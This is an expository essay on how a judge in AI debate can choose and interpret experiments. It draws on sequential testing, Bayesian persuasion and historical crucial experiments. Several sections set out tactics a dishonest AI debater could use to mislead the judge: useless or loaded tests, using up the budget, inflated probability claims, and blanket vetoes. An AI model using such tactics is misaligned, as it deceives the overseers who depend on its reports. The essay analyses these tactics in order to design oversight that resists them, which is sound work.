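The best test can also depend on who is ahead. Suppose an audit of the preprocessing code finds a serious bug half the time if the code caused the drop, but only 1 time in 100 if it didn't. The audit's divergence is 2.33 bits if B, who blames the code, is right, and 0.92 bits if A is right. An equally good audit of the data would have these two figures swapped. Chernoff's rule is to act as though the leading claim were true, so a judge would audit the code if leaning towards B and the data if leaning towards A.

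That can go wrong early on, when the leader may be ahead by luck. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, simulated a search for the one odd coin among three. Chernoff's rule took 201 tosses on average, while a rival rule from Box and Hill's *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (1967) took 140. Chernoff accepted the criticism in his review. His proofs concern very long series of cheap observations, whereas a debate might have a budget for only three reruns.

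Box and Hill started from expected information gain but replaced it with an upper bound that was easier to calculate. For two claims the bound is

$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[D(A\|B)+D(B\|A)\bigr].$$

The upper bound can be very loose. For Rerun 2 at even odds, it gives 1.91 bits, nearly twice the judge's 1 bit of uncertainty. Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximise an upper bound. But with two claims, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every experiment, so the ranking doesn't depend on the judge's starting odds, which suits debate.

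When the result is a measurement, an older and simpler rule is to run the experiment on which the two predictions differ most. *GPdoemd* (2018) traces it to Hunter and Reiner in 1965. The trouble is that a wide gap means little if the measurement is noisy. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the debaters predict $m_A$ and $m_B$. The divergence is then

$$\frac{(m_A-m_B)^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}$$

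bits. If A predicts 91% accuracy and B predicts 86%, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 4.5 bits. A test with an 8-point gap between predictions and a standard deviation of 8 points gives only 0.7. When all the candidate experiments are equally noisy, as *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) shows, Box and Hill's rule reduces to choosing the largest disagreement.

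### A third explanation

Ranking experiments by divergence per unit no longer works when the judge has more than two claims to tell apart. A third explanation may be that neither change would have hurt accuracy alone and the drop came from the two together. Suppose A is right, and one test takes 1 unit per run and gives one bit of evidence against B's claim, while another takes 100 units per run and gives one bit against the combined explanation. The judge needs evidence against both, so it makes sense to run the tests equally often, which takes 101 units per pair.

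A mix of tests should be scored by dividing its average information by its average cost. Vershinin and colleagues use the name "bit-per-buck" for the mistake of dividing each test's information by its own cost first, then choosing the mix that does best against whichever rival has the lower score. Because the expensive test scores only 0.01 per unit of cost, balancing the scores means running it a hundred times for every run of the cheap one, which costs about a hundred times as much as the sensible plan. In *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025), they simulated 32 hypotheses and 16 tests with very different costs. The total cost was about 4,700 units with the bit-per-buck rule, 855 with Chernoff's original rule and 415 with the corrected one.

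### When to stop

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, is the standard way to decide between two claims. The judge sets a threshold for the odds, such as 19 to 1, and repeats the experiment until the odds in favor of either claim reach it. A judge who fixed the number of runs beforehand would need nearly thirty runs of Rerun 1 to be right 95% of the time. Wald's test needs about fifteen on average, because the judge can stop early when the results mostly agree.

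The threshold allows for lucky streaks, so testing can stop as soon as one side reaches it. If B is right, the chance that the odds on A ever reach 19 times their starting value is at most 1 in 19, however long the testing goes on. This limit holds only if every run counts, including the disappointing ones, and if the probabilities used in the likelihood ratios are correct.

The odds also compare only the claims on the list. If both debaters are wrong, further tests will usually still push the judge towards whichever is less wrong, a weakness that *GPdoemd* points out in Box and Hill's method. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018) describes an alternative that tests separately whether each model fits the data and continues until only one passes. A judge could do the same with the debaters' claims, and leave the question open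 if neither passes.

### When only the verdict matters

Lindley's measure suits someone who wants knowledge for its own sake. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives one case in which it is also exactly the right measure for a decision, where the judge reports a probability and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. But in the procedure set out earlier, the judge usually has to name a winner, and moving from 80% to 90% confidence in the same debater doesn't change which one it names.

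The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision. Suppose the judge loses $L$ units for a wrong verdict and nothing for a right one. At even odds, the judge expects to lose $0.5L$ without a test, $0.35L$ after Rerun 1 and $0.05L$ after Rerun 2. Rerun 1 uses 1 unit and Rerun 2 uses 10, so their net values are $0.15L - 1$ and $0.45L - 10$. If the judge can run only one test, it should run neither when $L$ is below about 7, Rerun 1 when $L$ is between 7 and 30, and Rerun 2 when $L$ is above 30.

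This gives another stopping rule. Suppose $L$ is 100 and the judge is 95% confident. The expected loss from a wrong verdict is then 5 units, so even a perfect test would be worth only 5, and the judge shouldn't spend 10 units on another Rerun 2. The extra run in the last row of the table is similarly wasteful. Once Rerun 2 has put the odds at 19 to 1, a contrary result from Rerun 1 can only halve them, so the extra run adds 0.01 bits but never changes the verdict.

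Considering one test at a time can mislead the judge in the opposite direction. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in A, which is odds of 4 to 1. One negative result from Rerun 1 would reduce the odds to 2 to 1, and the verdict would still be A. A single run therefore has no value, and a judge who looked only one step ahead would stop. But three negative results would reduce the odds to 1 to 2 and reverse the verdict, so a series of three runs has some value. Chernoff's review suggests that the judge check whether some number of repeats of an experiment would be better than stopping and, if so, run the experiment once and check again.

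Information and decision value can rank the same two tests differently. At even odds, the audit of the preprocessing code offers 0.28 bits of information and leads to a correct verdict 74.5% of the time. A test that is right 78% of the time, whichever side is right, offers only 0.24 bits. The audit usually finds nothing, but it scores higher on information because finding a bug would nearly settle the dispute. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) notes that Box and Hill's criterion can rank one design above another that is uniformly better at reaching the right conclusion. A judge who must name a winner should choose the 78% test, but one who may leave the question open might prefer the audit, especially if a wrong verdict would be much worse than none.

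### Whose probabilities?

All these calculations assume that somebody knows how likely each result is under each claim. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists two inputs: the probabilities of the claims before the experiment, and a simulator that can generate possible results for each claim. A judge who needed a debate to understand the question may have neither. Lacking the simulator is the bigger problem, since the judge can start at even odds, and Box and Hill's ranking of tests between two claims doesn't use the prior probabilities.

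An obvious way to choose between experiments is to use the debaters' own predictions. The debaters know the most about the subject, and the procedure already has each of them predict the results. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which AI agents defend rival theories and the expected information gain is calculated from the models each side supplies.

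But debaters are rewarded for winning, and even an honest one can be overconfident. Suppose they give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for Rerun 1, when the true figures are 0.7 and 0.4. The judge would think Rerun 1 was as informative as Rerun 2 at a tenth of the price. After one positive result, the judge would be 95% confident in A, when only 64% is justified. Exaggerated predictions therefore distort both the choice of test and the interpretation of its result. Designers could use many training debates with known answers to check whether 95% predictions come true 95% of the time for debaters defending the truth. One debate isn't enough for this check, and a dishonest debater has further reasons to misstate its predictions.

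A neutral model has no stake in the result. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder et al., 2025) estimates a model's beliefs by asking it the same true-or-false question many times and counting the answers. The judge could use this method by asking a model to assume that A is right and predict whether accuracy will recover, then asking again assuming that B is right. If the model answers yes 21 times out of 30 under A's claim, the paper's formula gives a probability of 22/32, or 0.69. The count measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which may differ from how often the answer is correct. Still, about two thirds of the findings that surprised the paper's system also surprised human experts, so its beliefs had some relation to informed opinion.

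A weak model may not predict experimental results well enough to choose the right experiment. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had ten AI agents choose chemical experiments to find which of 20 reaction mechanisms was at work. The weaker agents could usually tell which mechanisms were still plausible and how they differed, but were less reliable at predicting what each would produce in a given experiment. A program that fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data and simulated the results did better than any of the agents. Where a trustworthy simulator exists, the judge should probably use it rather than rely on anyone's opinion.

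The executor can also measure $\sigma$ for the formula without relying on either debater, by retraining the old version of the model a few times with different random seeds to see how much accuracy varies by chance. This uses some of the budget, and it doesn't measure the accuracy to expect if each claim is true.

A rough estimate is often enough to choose an experiment. If the true figures for Rerun 2 were 0.9 and 0.1, it would give 0.53 bits, still more than ten runs of Rerun 1 would give. A neutral model that could tell a strong test from a weak one would choose correctly here even if its figures were slightly wrong. The same error matters more for the verdict, because the judge would claim 95% confidence when it should have 90%.

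### Rules that need no probabilities

Designers could avoid the estimates by giving each debater one experiment. An honest debater who knows of a decisive test can then have it run, whatever the judge thinks of it. If one debater picks Rerun 1 and the other Rerun 2, the two use 11 units and the verdict is as accurate as with Rerun 2 alone, so the rule wastes only the one unit spent on Rerun 1. Splitting a ten-unit budget equally between the debaters works much worse. Neither has enough for Rerun 2, and each can only run Rerun 1 five times, which reduces the chance of a correct verdict from 95% to 84%.

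Ignoring the evidence so far can also waste many experiments when there are many possible tests. In another of the coin simulations by Meeter and colleagues, with three coins, picking one at random for each toss took 1.8 times as many tosses as choosing by a rule that used the earlier results. With twelve coins, it took four times as many. With two debaters and two tests, fewer experiments are wasted, so a fixed rule is easier to justify.

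Another option is to run the cheapest test that both debaters accept. Agreeing on what each result would mean removes much of the argument about probabilities. In the accuracy dispute, though, this rule would select Rerun 1, which gives the right verdict only 65% of the time. Designers could add a minimum strength, for instance by requiring both sides to agree that either result would change the odds by a factor of at least ten. Rerun 2 meets that standard, but Rerun 1 doesn't. A debater who expects to lose any informative test would still have a reason to veto them all, so the rule needs a default for when the debaters can't agree, such as letting a neutral model choose from the tests they proposed.

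## Will a dishonest debater propose useless or loaded tests?

A debater who knows its claim is false would usually prefer no test. Suppose the new data did cause the drop in accuracy, and B, who blames the preprocessing, knows it. If the judge starts at even odds and interprets results correctly, Rerun 1 will raise the judge's confidence in A to about 55% on average, and Rerun 2 to about 90%.

B's preference can change when the judge has to name a winner. If the judge is already 60% confident in A, B is certain to lose without a test. Rerun 1 has a 30% chance of a negative result even though A is right, and that result would cut the judge's confidence in A to 43%. B should therefore ask for Rerun 1 rather than Rerun 2, which would give it only a 5% chance of winning. Kovařík and Carey similarly expected that a losing player may complicate a debate on purpose to make the outcome more random,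 as people do in Go. If the judge were instead 60% confident in B, B would refuse every test, because even with Rerun 1 it would lose the debate 70% of the time.

The judge shouldn't reject a test just because the losing side asked for it. When the judge is 60% confident, Rerun 1 raises its chance of naming the right winner from 60% to 66%.

### Bad proposals and the best replies

The simplest trick is to propose a test that can't separate the claims. B might suggest retraining the model with both changes reversed. This sounds relevant, and the model will probably recover, which B could then present as support for its claim. A's best reply is that its own claim also predicts a recovery. The judge can then reject the test because the two predictions are identical. This defense works whenever both debaters have to state their predictions before the run.

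B can also block the stronger test by using up a small part of the budget. If the judge has ten units and B gets it to run Rerun 1 once, the remaining nine are too few for Rerun 2, and the judge can only repeat the weaker test. A should ask the judge to compare complete plans for all ten units before using any. If the rules let debaters take turns ordering tests and B goes first, A's request will come too late.

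An ambiguous result can spoil even a good test. Suppose A correctly predicts 91% accuracy, B predicts 86%, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. B persuades the judge to count only 94% or more as a win for A, and only 87% or less as a win for B. The test will then be inconclusive 91% of the time. A should ask for a single dividing line halfway between the predictions, at 88.5%, which would give A the win 89% of the time. This works for numerical results, but not for a result such as "the output looks cleaner".

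A biased procedure is harder to deal with. Suppose B proposes retraining with the new data and the old preprocessing, but for twice as many steps. Longer training raises accuracy whatever caused the drop. B says the chance of recovery is 0.95 if the preprocessing was to blame and 0.05 if the data was, but the second figure is really 0.8. If accuracy recovers, a judge who trusts B's figures will be 95% confident in B, when only 54% is justified.

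If A notices the extra steps, it can propose the same test with the original number of steps. If A suspects a bias but can't find it, it can ask for B's procedure to be run on the previous version of the model as a control. That version had neither change, so if its accuracy also rises well above the old figure, the procedure is biased. The control uses part of the budget, but the judge doesn't need to understand the flaw. Kovařík and Carey also mention holding a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

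Finally, B can refuse every test that A names. A's best reply is to ask B to name one it would accept. If B can't name any result that would count against its claim, that is a reason to doubt the claim. This reply is weaker when every feasible test is poor, because an honest debater might refuse them all too.

### A bias that everybody knows about

A bias can still do harm when the judge knows about it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict only the guilty and initially thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, and the judge knows exactly how it works.

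Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, although only 30 defendants are guilty. The judge makes the right decision 70 times, which is no better than acquitting everybody without an investigation.

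A debater whose claim has a 30% chance of being true could do the same while giving the judge only accurate figures. It could propose a test that always succeeds if the claim is true and succeeds three times in seven if it is false.

Cheaper checking may not stop a dishonest debater from proposing useless or loaded tests. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a persuader who chooses an experiment for an audience that can pay to verify what it hears. When verification becomes cheaper, the persuader chooses a less informative experiment. The paper contrasts this result with the predictions for a single listener and full commitment, a case closer to that of a judge who follows rules fixed beforehand.

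### When both sides can order tests

The prosecutor's trick depends on having no opponent. In a debate, A could respond to a loaded test by asking for another one. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study what happens when there are several persuaders. None of them knows the truth beforehand. They choose experiments at the same time, the experiments are free, and each persuader can choose any experiment, including one whose errors are linked to the errors in a rival's. The listener knows which experiments they chose and updates correctly on the results.

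With two or more persuaders, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener learns the whole truth. In an equilibrium, no persuader can gain by changing only its own choice. If two persuaders have exactly opposed interests and their payoffs are "fully non-linear", the listener learns the whole truth in every equilibrium where neither chooses at random. "Fully non-linear" means that, between any two possible truths, a persuader's payoff is not a straight-line function of the listener's probability.

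A win-or-lose verdict meets this condition. If the judge is 80% confident in A, B is losing and can only gain from another test, so it asks for one. If that puts B ahead, A asks for another. Somebody always wants a further test until the judge is certain. (Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the listener always has a single best action, so a verdict at exactly 50% would need a tie-breaking rule, but the same reasoning holds.)

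Now suppose that each debater's reward is the judge's probability for its claim, so that 70% confidence gives a reward of 0.7. A test may raise or lower that confidence, but the average over its possible results is still 70%, so a debater who doesn't know the truth expects to gain nothing from it. Any outcome is then an equilibrium, including one in which nobody tests anything. The scoring rule in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate works this way when one debater answers 0 and the other answers 1, so it would give debaters who were unsure of the facts no reason to find them out.

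Gentzkow and Kamenica stress that their main results depend on assumptions, several of which fail in real debates. Experiments aren't free, a debater can't order just any experiment, and a dishonest debater may know more than it admits. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that useless information can't distract the listener from a rival's evidence, because the listener can process everything without effort. But if the judge has a limited budget, running B's test can leave too little to run A's.

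*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or reduce the information persuaders reveal. Competing persuaders are guaranteed never to reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences, exactly when each can produce any more informative outcome by itself, whatever the others reveal. In the ten-unit example, B's single Rerun 1 violates this condition because A can no longer order the more informative Rerun 2. Designers could restore part of the guarantee by reserving enough of the budget for each debater to run one strong test.

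Some laboratory evidence suggests that an opponent helps. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), adding a second persuader increased the total information revealed and the listener's earnings. The first persuader also used its noisy signalling device less than a lone persuader did. The two persuaders still revealed less than the full information the theory predicted.

### When the judge can check only one fact

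Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyse the tightest possible budget, a single check. A speaker knows two facts and wants the listener to accept a request, whatever those facts are. The listener wants to accept only justified requests and can check one of the facts with perfect accuracy. The listener chooses in advance a rule for what to check and when to accept, aiming for the lowest chance of a mistake.

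In Glazer and Rubinstein's main example, each fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the two numbers add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can check one number and accept the request if that number is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The listener does better by letting the speaker choose which number to show and accepting if it is at least 2/3. This rule is wrong only one time in six, and they prove that no other rule does better, even one that checks at random.

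Some mistakes are unavoidable when the listener can check only one statement. Suppose a request is justified only if two statements are both true, and three speakers each claim that they are. One speaker is honest, one is lying about the first statement, and one is lying about the second. Whichever statement the listener checks, one of the liars will pass, and the listener can reject both liars only by rejecting the honest speaker too. The probabilities of a mistake with each speaker therefore add up to at least one.

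Even so, the best rule for two facts is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share $\delta$ of requests is justified, a listener who rejects everything is wrong with probability $\delta$. A listener who tosses a coin to decide which fact to check, and accepts if the speaker told the truth about it, is wrong with probability at most $(1-\delta)/2$. The smaller of these two probabilities is at most 1/3. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the listener never needs anything more random than a fair coin.

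*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows that a single check can sometimes reveal everything. In one example, a job candidate knows how good they are at maths and at coding, and wants the firm to think their combined skill is as high as possible. The firm can test only one skill. It asks the candidate to choose the probability of each test, and treats those probabilities as a statement of the candidate's relative skills.

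Suppose the candidate scores 6 in maths and 2 in coding. An honest candidate asks for the maths test with probability 3/4. If the firm gives that test, it sees a 6 and infers a 2 in coding. If it gives the coding test, it sees a 2 and infers a 6 in maths. Either way, it learns that the total is 8. A candidate who falsely claims to be equally good at both asks for each test with probability 1/2. The maths test then suggests a total of 12 and the coding test a total of 4, so the firm's average estimate is still

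$$\tfrac12(6+6) + \tfrac12(2+2) = 8 .$$

Lying gains the candidate nothing, and a candidate who dislikes risk would rather be honest.

This depends on what the candidate wants. If the firm hires anybody with a total of at least 10, an honest candidate with 6 and 2 never gets the job, but the lie works half the time. Carroll and Egorov give the exact condition for two qualities. Let $V(x,y)$ be the payoff from convincing the listener that the qualities are $x$ and $y$, with $V(0,0)=0$. The payoff never falls when a quality rises. The listener can learn everything if and only if

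$$V(x,y) \le V(x,0) + V(0,y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$. The hiring threshold fails this test, because scores of 6 and 6 earn the job, but a 6 in one skill and nothing in the other doesn't. For any number of qualities, full learning is possible if each strength adds no more to the payoff when the others are already high. It is impossible if each strength always adds more.

A debate about a claim with several necessary parts has the same problem as the hiring threshold. If B wins only when two statements are both true, B gains nothing by proving just one of them, so the condition fails. If exactly one of the statements is a lie, a judge who checks one at random will catch it only half the time.

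An honest opponent who knows the facts can solve this. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example with the two numbers, the judge could make the speaker state both. The opponent would point to any false number, the judge would check it, and the mistakes would disappear. One pixel is enough in the photograph game for the same reason. If the opponent can't tell which statement is false, the judge still faces Glazer and Rubinstein's problem.

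Debate meets some of the assumptions in both models, since designers can fix the judge's rule beforehand and the number of checks is small. But both models also assume that the speaker knows every fact and that a check is always accurate, and neither assumption holds for a rerun.

### Rules on predictions, costs and vetoes

For now, the case for or against each of the following rules rests on the incentives it creates.

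A dishonest debater can make a good test useless even when both sides commit to predictions in advance. B knows that the new data caused the drop, so its safest course is to predict the same result as A, that accuracy will recover without that data. A then has to show that this prediction is inconsistent with B's claim. If the preprocessing was to blame, it is hard to see why a model that still uses it would recover, and the judge may be able to settle that by reasoning. Having both sides write their predictions in secret would help a little, although B can often guess what A will predict.

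Making the loser pay for the test discourages gambling. Suppose the winner gains one point, the loser loses one, and the loser also pays the winner a charge of $k$ points. In the case where the judge is 60% confident in A, B is certain to lose one point without a test. If it asks for Rerun 1, it expects

$$0.3(1+k) - 0.7(1+k) = -0.4(1+k)$$

points. This is better than $-1$ unless $k$ is more than 1.5, so the charge has to be larger than the original stake to stop B. It would equally stop an honest debater who was behind and saw only a 30% chance of winning the test. The payment should go to the winner, because if both debaters could lose points together, they would have a reason to cooperate. Kovařík and Carey give the example of penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate, which could lead them to keep quiet about each other's faults.

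An unlimited veto mainly helps whoever is ahead, so a limited one is more useful. Each debater could nominate three tests and strike out two of its opponent's, so a debater that knows three strong tests will keep one. The veto also lets the honest debater strike out a test it thinks is biased without explaining the bias to the judge. The rule works less well when only one good test exists.

Another rule lets each debater choose the test on which its opponent must stake its claim. An honest debater can aim at the weakest point of a false claim, as in ordinary debate. Suppose both debaters choose tests as strong as Rerun 2, which a true claim passes 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. The judge names a winner only if one claim passes and the other fails. If the two tests are independent, the honest debater wins about 90% of the time, the liar wins once in 400, and the question stays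 open about 10% of the time. A single Rerun 2 would give the wrong verdict one time in twenty, so staking makes wrong verdicts much rarer, but it requires two tests instead of one.

A dishonest debater may propose an unfair test. If A claims that new data lowered accuracy, B might say that removing any tenth of that data should restore it. A never claimed that. A must be free to reject predictions that don't follow from its claim, or the rule will reward whichever debater can invent the harshest test.

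Penalising uninformative proposals is harder to get right. A penalty based on the result would punish some sensible tests, such as the audit of the preprocessing code, which usually finds nothing. A penalty based on expected information gain avoids this problem but relies on predictions that the proposer may exaggerate. It would be fairer to penalise a debater during training if its tests were repeatedly much less informative than it had predicted.

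### When the honest debater is unsure

An honest debater may not want the strongest test either. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that the data caused the drop, and the judge agrees. Rerun 2, the stronger test, would give A a 50% chance of winning. Rerun 1 would give it 55%, because the small copy often recovers even when A is wrong. Rerun 2 would offer A the better chance only if A were more than 58% sure of its claim. At 60%, Rerun 2's advantage would be only one percentage point, so even a small extra charge for using it could make A choose Rerun 1.

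Designers shouldn't rely on debaters to choose the most informative test. Debaters can suggest tests and point out faults in them, but the judge or a neutral model should make the final choice. The judge also shouldn't treat a debater's refusal of a test as strong evidence of dishonesty, because an honest debater who is unsure may refuse for the same reasons as a liar.

Uncertainty also makes harsh penalties risky. Some of Carroll and Egorov's rules work by treating anyone caught in a false statement as having no good qualities. They point out that these rules are fragile, because a speaker who is even slightly wrong about itself will leave the listener with a belief far from the truth. Similarly, if any failed prediction lost the debate, an honest debater would lose for predicting 91% accuracy when the rerun gave 90%. The judge could avoid this by weighing how far the result was from each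 prediction. For an exam in which students don't know their own relative skills, Carroll and Egorov suggest asking several questions instead of one, but leave open how many.

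## Can one experiment settle a dispute?

A debater who loses a fair test can still refuse to accept the result. Suppose Debater A blames the new data for the model's low accuracy, but accuracy stays low when the executor retrains the model without that data. Debater A replies that the executor must have left some of it in by mistake. The judge then has to decide whether the experiment has settled the dispute.

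### Bacon's crossroads and Foucault's mirror

In his *Novum Organum* of 1620, the philosopher Francis Bacon advised anyone deciding between two explanations to look for a case that fits only one of them. He compared such a case to the crosses that marked the way at road junctions, and later writers called it a crucial experiment. The reasoning is that if only two explanations are possible and an experiment refutes one, the other must be true by elimination.

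In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a 1906 book, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physics has no crucial experiments. One of his main examples was a test of what light is. Newton's followers held the emission theory, which says that light consists of tiny projectiles. They explained why light bends when it enters water by supposing that water attracts the projectiles, which would make light travel faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied that light travels more slowly in water.

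In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water. He sent one beam through air and another through a three-metre tube of water, and both bounced off a rapidly spinning mirror. The mirror turned slightly while the light was travelling, so the slower beam came back further out of place. The beam through water made a greenish spot, which would appear to the left of the colourless spot from the other beam if light was faster in water, and to the right if it was slower. Foucault saw it on the right, and many physicists considered the matter closed.

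Duhem's first objection was that the prediction "faster in water" depended on auxiliary assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles, as well as on the idea that light consists of projectiles. Foucault's result meant that something in Newton's optics was false, but not necessarily that idea. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a new emission theory to fit the result if they had thought it worth trying.

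He gave another example in which somebody did find a way to keep a claim that an experiment seemed to refute. Otto Wiener had tested a claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates, using a photographic plate to record where the light was bright. Wiener assumed that brightness depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that the claim could still be true if brightness depended on potential energy instead.

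Duhem wrote that a watchmaker can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor has to diagnose a patient from symptoms that involve the whole body. He thought a physicist was in the doctor's position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he limited the argument to physics and accepted that some other sciences could test their claims more directly. Retraining a model is closer to repairing a watch, because the team can put back one old part and leave everything else unchanged. The debaters must still assume that the run used the right data and that the test set is sound.

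### When both sides are wrong

Duhem's second objection was that refuting one theory doesn't prove its rival, because physicists can never be sure they have thought of every possibility. Light might be neither a projectile nor a vibration in a material medium. James Clerk Maxwell had already described it as an electrical disturbance.

Later physics supports Duhem. Physicists gave up the ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel, and from 1905 Einstein argued that light sometimes behaves like particles, though not like Newton's. But physicists still accept Foucault's finding that light is slower in water. Cassini (2015) argues in *Crucial Experiments Vindicated* that scientists can describe such a result in terms that favour neither theory. Cassini also separates a successful crucial experiment, which supports one theory and counts against its rivals, from a decisive one,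 which gives sufficient reason to accept or reject a theory. This is a reason to make leaf claims in a debate narrow, since one experiment can settle "light is slower in water" much more safely than "light is a wave".

The accuracy dispute has the same gap between its two claims, since the data and the preprocessing might have done the damage together. Running both of the reruns that the debaters first proposed would help:

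| Without the new data | With the old preprocessing | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Stays low | The data |
| Stays low | Recovers | The preprocessing |
| Recovers | Recovers | The two changes together |
| Stays low | Stays low | Either change is enough, or the cause is something else |

Two of the four outcomes favor neither debater. For the outcome in the last row, the judge could order a rerun with both changes reversed. That test would now show whether the cause was something else, though it couldn't help the judge choose between A and B.

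The designers could instead make the debaters argue for a claim and its denial, such as "the data caused the drop" and "it did not", so that one of them must be right. But a denial alone predicts very little. It would be true if the preprocessing, a faulty test set or anything else had caused the drop, so its defender has to pick one of these causes before the judge can work out a likelihood ratio.

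### A judge's objection becomes a test

The historical case closest to the proposal also concerned light. In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize for work on diffraction, the way light spreads around obstacles, and Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory. According to Photoniques (2019), a French optics magazine, three of the five judges preferred the emission theory. One of them, the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, worked out from Fresnel's equations that the centre of a small round disc's shadow should be as bright as if the disc weren't there.

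This looked absurd, and *Seven Concepts Attributed to Siméon-Denis Poisson* (2022) describes Poisson as convinced that the test would disprove the theory. François Arago, another judge, ran the test with a two-millimetre metal disc stuck to a glass plate with wax. He saw the spot, and Fresnel won the prize in 1819.

This dispute had much of what a designer would want from a debate. An opponent chose the test and committed himself beforehand by calling the predicted result absurd. Fresnel couldn't disown the prediction because it followed from his own equations. Arago was a less satisfactory choice to run the experiment because he favoured the wave theory, but anyone who doubted him could repeat it with a disc stuck to a piece of glass.

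The test did need auxiliary assumptions. *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism* (Leconte, 2004) lists some, including that the disc is perfectly circular and that distant parts of the wave contribute nothing to the spot. A real disc only has to be nearly circular, but its edge must be smooth. In a simulation of a four-millimetre disc, ripples of a tenth of a millimetre around the edge almost remove the spot. If Arago had used a rough disc and seen only darkness, Poisson would have wrongly claimed victory. A rough edge can hide the spot but can hardly create one, so Arago's success was much harder to explain away than a failure would have been.

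Historians disagree about how much the spot influenced the judges. *State of the field*, a review of work on novel predictions, cites Giere and Worrall on opposite sides, and Leconte reports Worrall's suggestion that it may have carried little weight. The Académie des sciences' *350 Years of Science* adds that Poisson admired Fresnel's mathematics but wasn't really convinced he should give up Newton's optics. Supporters of the emission theory stayed active, and in 1838 Arago proposed the comparison of speeds that Foucault later made. The spot showed that Fresnel's equations were right about a disc, which was enough to judge an entry on diffraction, but the question of what light is stayed open for decades.

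### A bet on the shape of the Earth

In January 1870 John Hampden, who believed that the Earth was flat, offered to bet £500 (about £75,000 today, according to the Law Gazette) that nobody could show him a curved stretch of inland water. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, accepted. They agreed on John Walsh, the editor of *The Field*, as referee, and Hampden then asked for a second referee of his own. In *Letters to John Hampden*, Wallace required only that this person hold a public position and not be a personal acquaintance. Hampden chose William Carpenter, who had written a book defending the flat Earth.

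They used a straight six-mile stretch of canal in Norfolk. Wallace rested a telescope on a bridge at one end and fixed a black band at the same height above the water on a bridge at the other. He put up a pole halfway between them, with a disc at that height. The disc would cover the band if the water was flat, and would appear about five feet above it if the Earth was round. Before the test, Hampden, Carpenter and Walsh all approved a diagram of the two possible views. Hampden had already written of a similar plan that it "cannot fail to be thoroughly convincing one way or the other".

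The disc appeared well above the band. Carpenter signed a sketch of the view as accurate but said it proved nothing, because the telescope wasn't level and had no cross-hair. So Wallace borrowed a surveyor's level, which had a cross-hair and could be set level. The disc now appeared below the cross-hair, and the band about the same distance below the disc. Carpenter said "Beautiful!" and declared that the equal gaps proved the three points were in a straight line. But if the disc and band had been in a straight line with the telescope, one would have hidden the other.

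Hampden refused to look through either instrument. Walsh, who was by then the umpire, read the reports and ruled for Wallace without hesitation. Hampden never accepted the ruling. He spent the next fifteen years calling Wallace a thief and a swindler, and went to prison for libel. He also got his stake back, because the law let the loser of a bet reclaim money that the stakeholder had not yet paid out. Wallace reckoned that the affair cost him considerably more than £500.

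Everyone agreed on what the telescopes showed, and the diagram was quite a good advance commitment. But it covered only what the observers would see, not whether an unlevelled telescope was adequate for the test. Carpenter could therefore sign the sketch and still reject the conclusion. A more complete agreement might have removed that excuse, but it probably wouldn't have changed Hampden's mind. Among modern theorists of consciousness, too, agreeing on predictions has not guaranteed that the losers change their minds.

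### Excuses that turn out to be right

Hampden's excuses were bad, but some similar excuses have led to discoveries. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Imre Lakatos imagines a planet that strays from the path predicted by Newton's laws. A Newtonian keeps the laws and proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling the first one off course. When telescopes find nothing, the Newtonian suggests that a dust cloud hides the small planet. A satellite then finds no cloud, and the Newtonian blames the satellite's instruments.

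Lakatos thought that scientists normally protect a "hard core" of central claims by changing a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. He considered this reasonable as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Otherwise, the research programme is degenerating. The philosopher Donald Gillies compares two anomalies that looked very much alike before they were explained. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers solved the problem by finding another planet, Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but scientists solved that problem by replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's.

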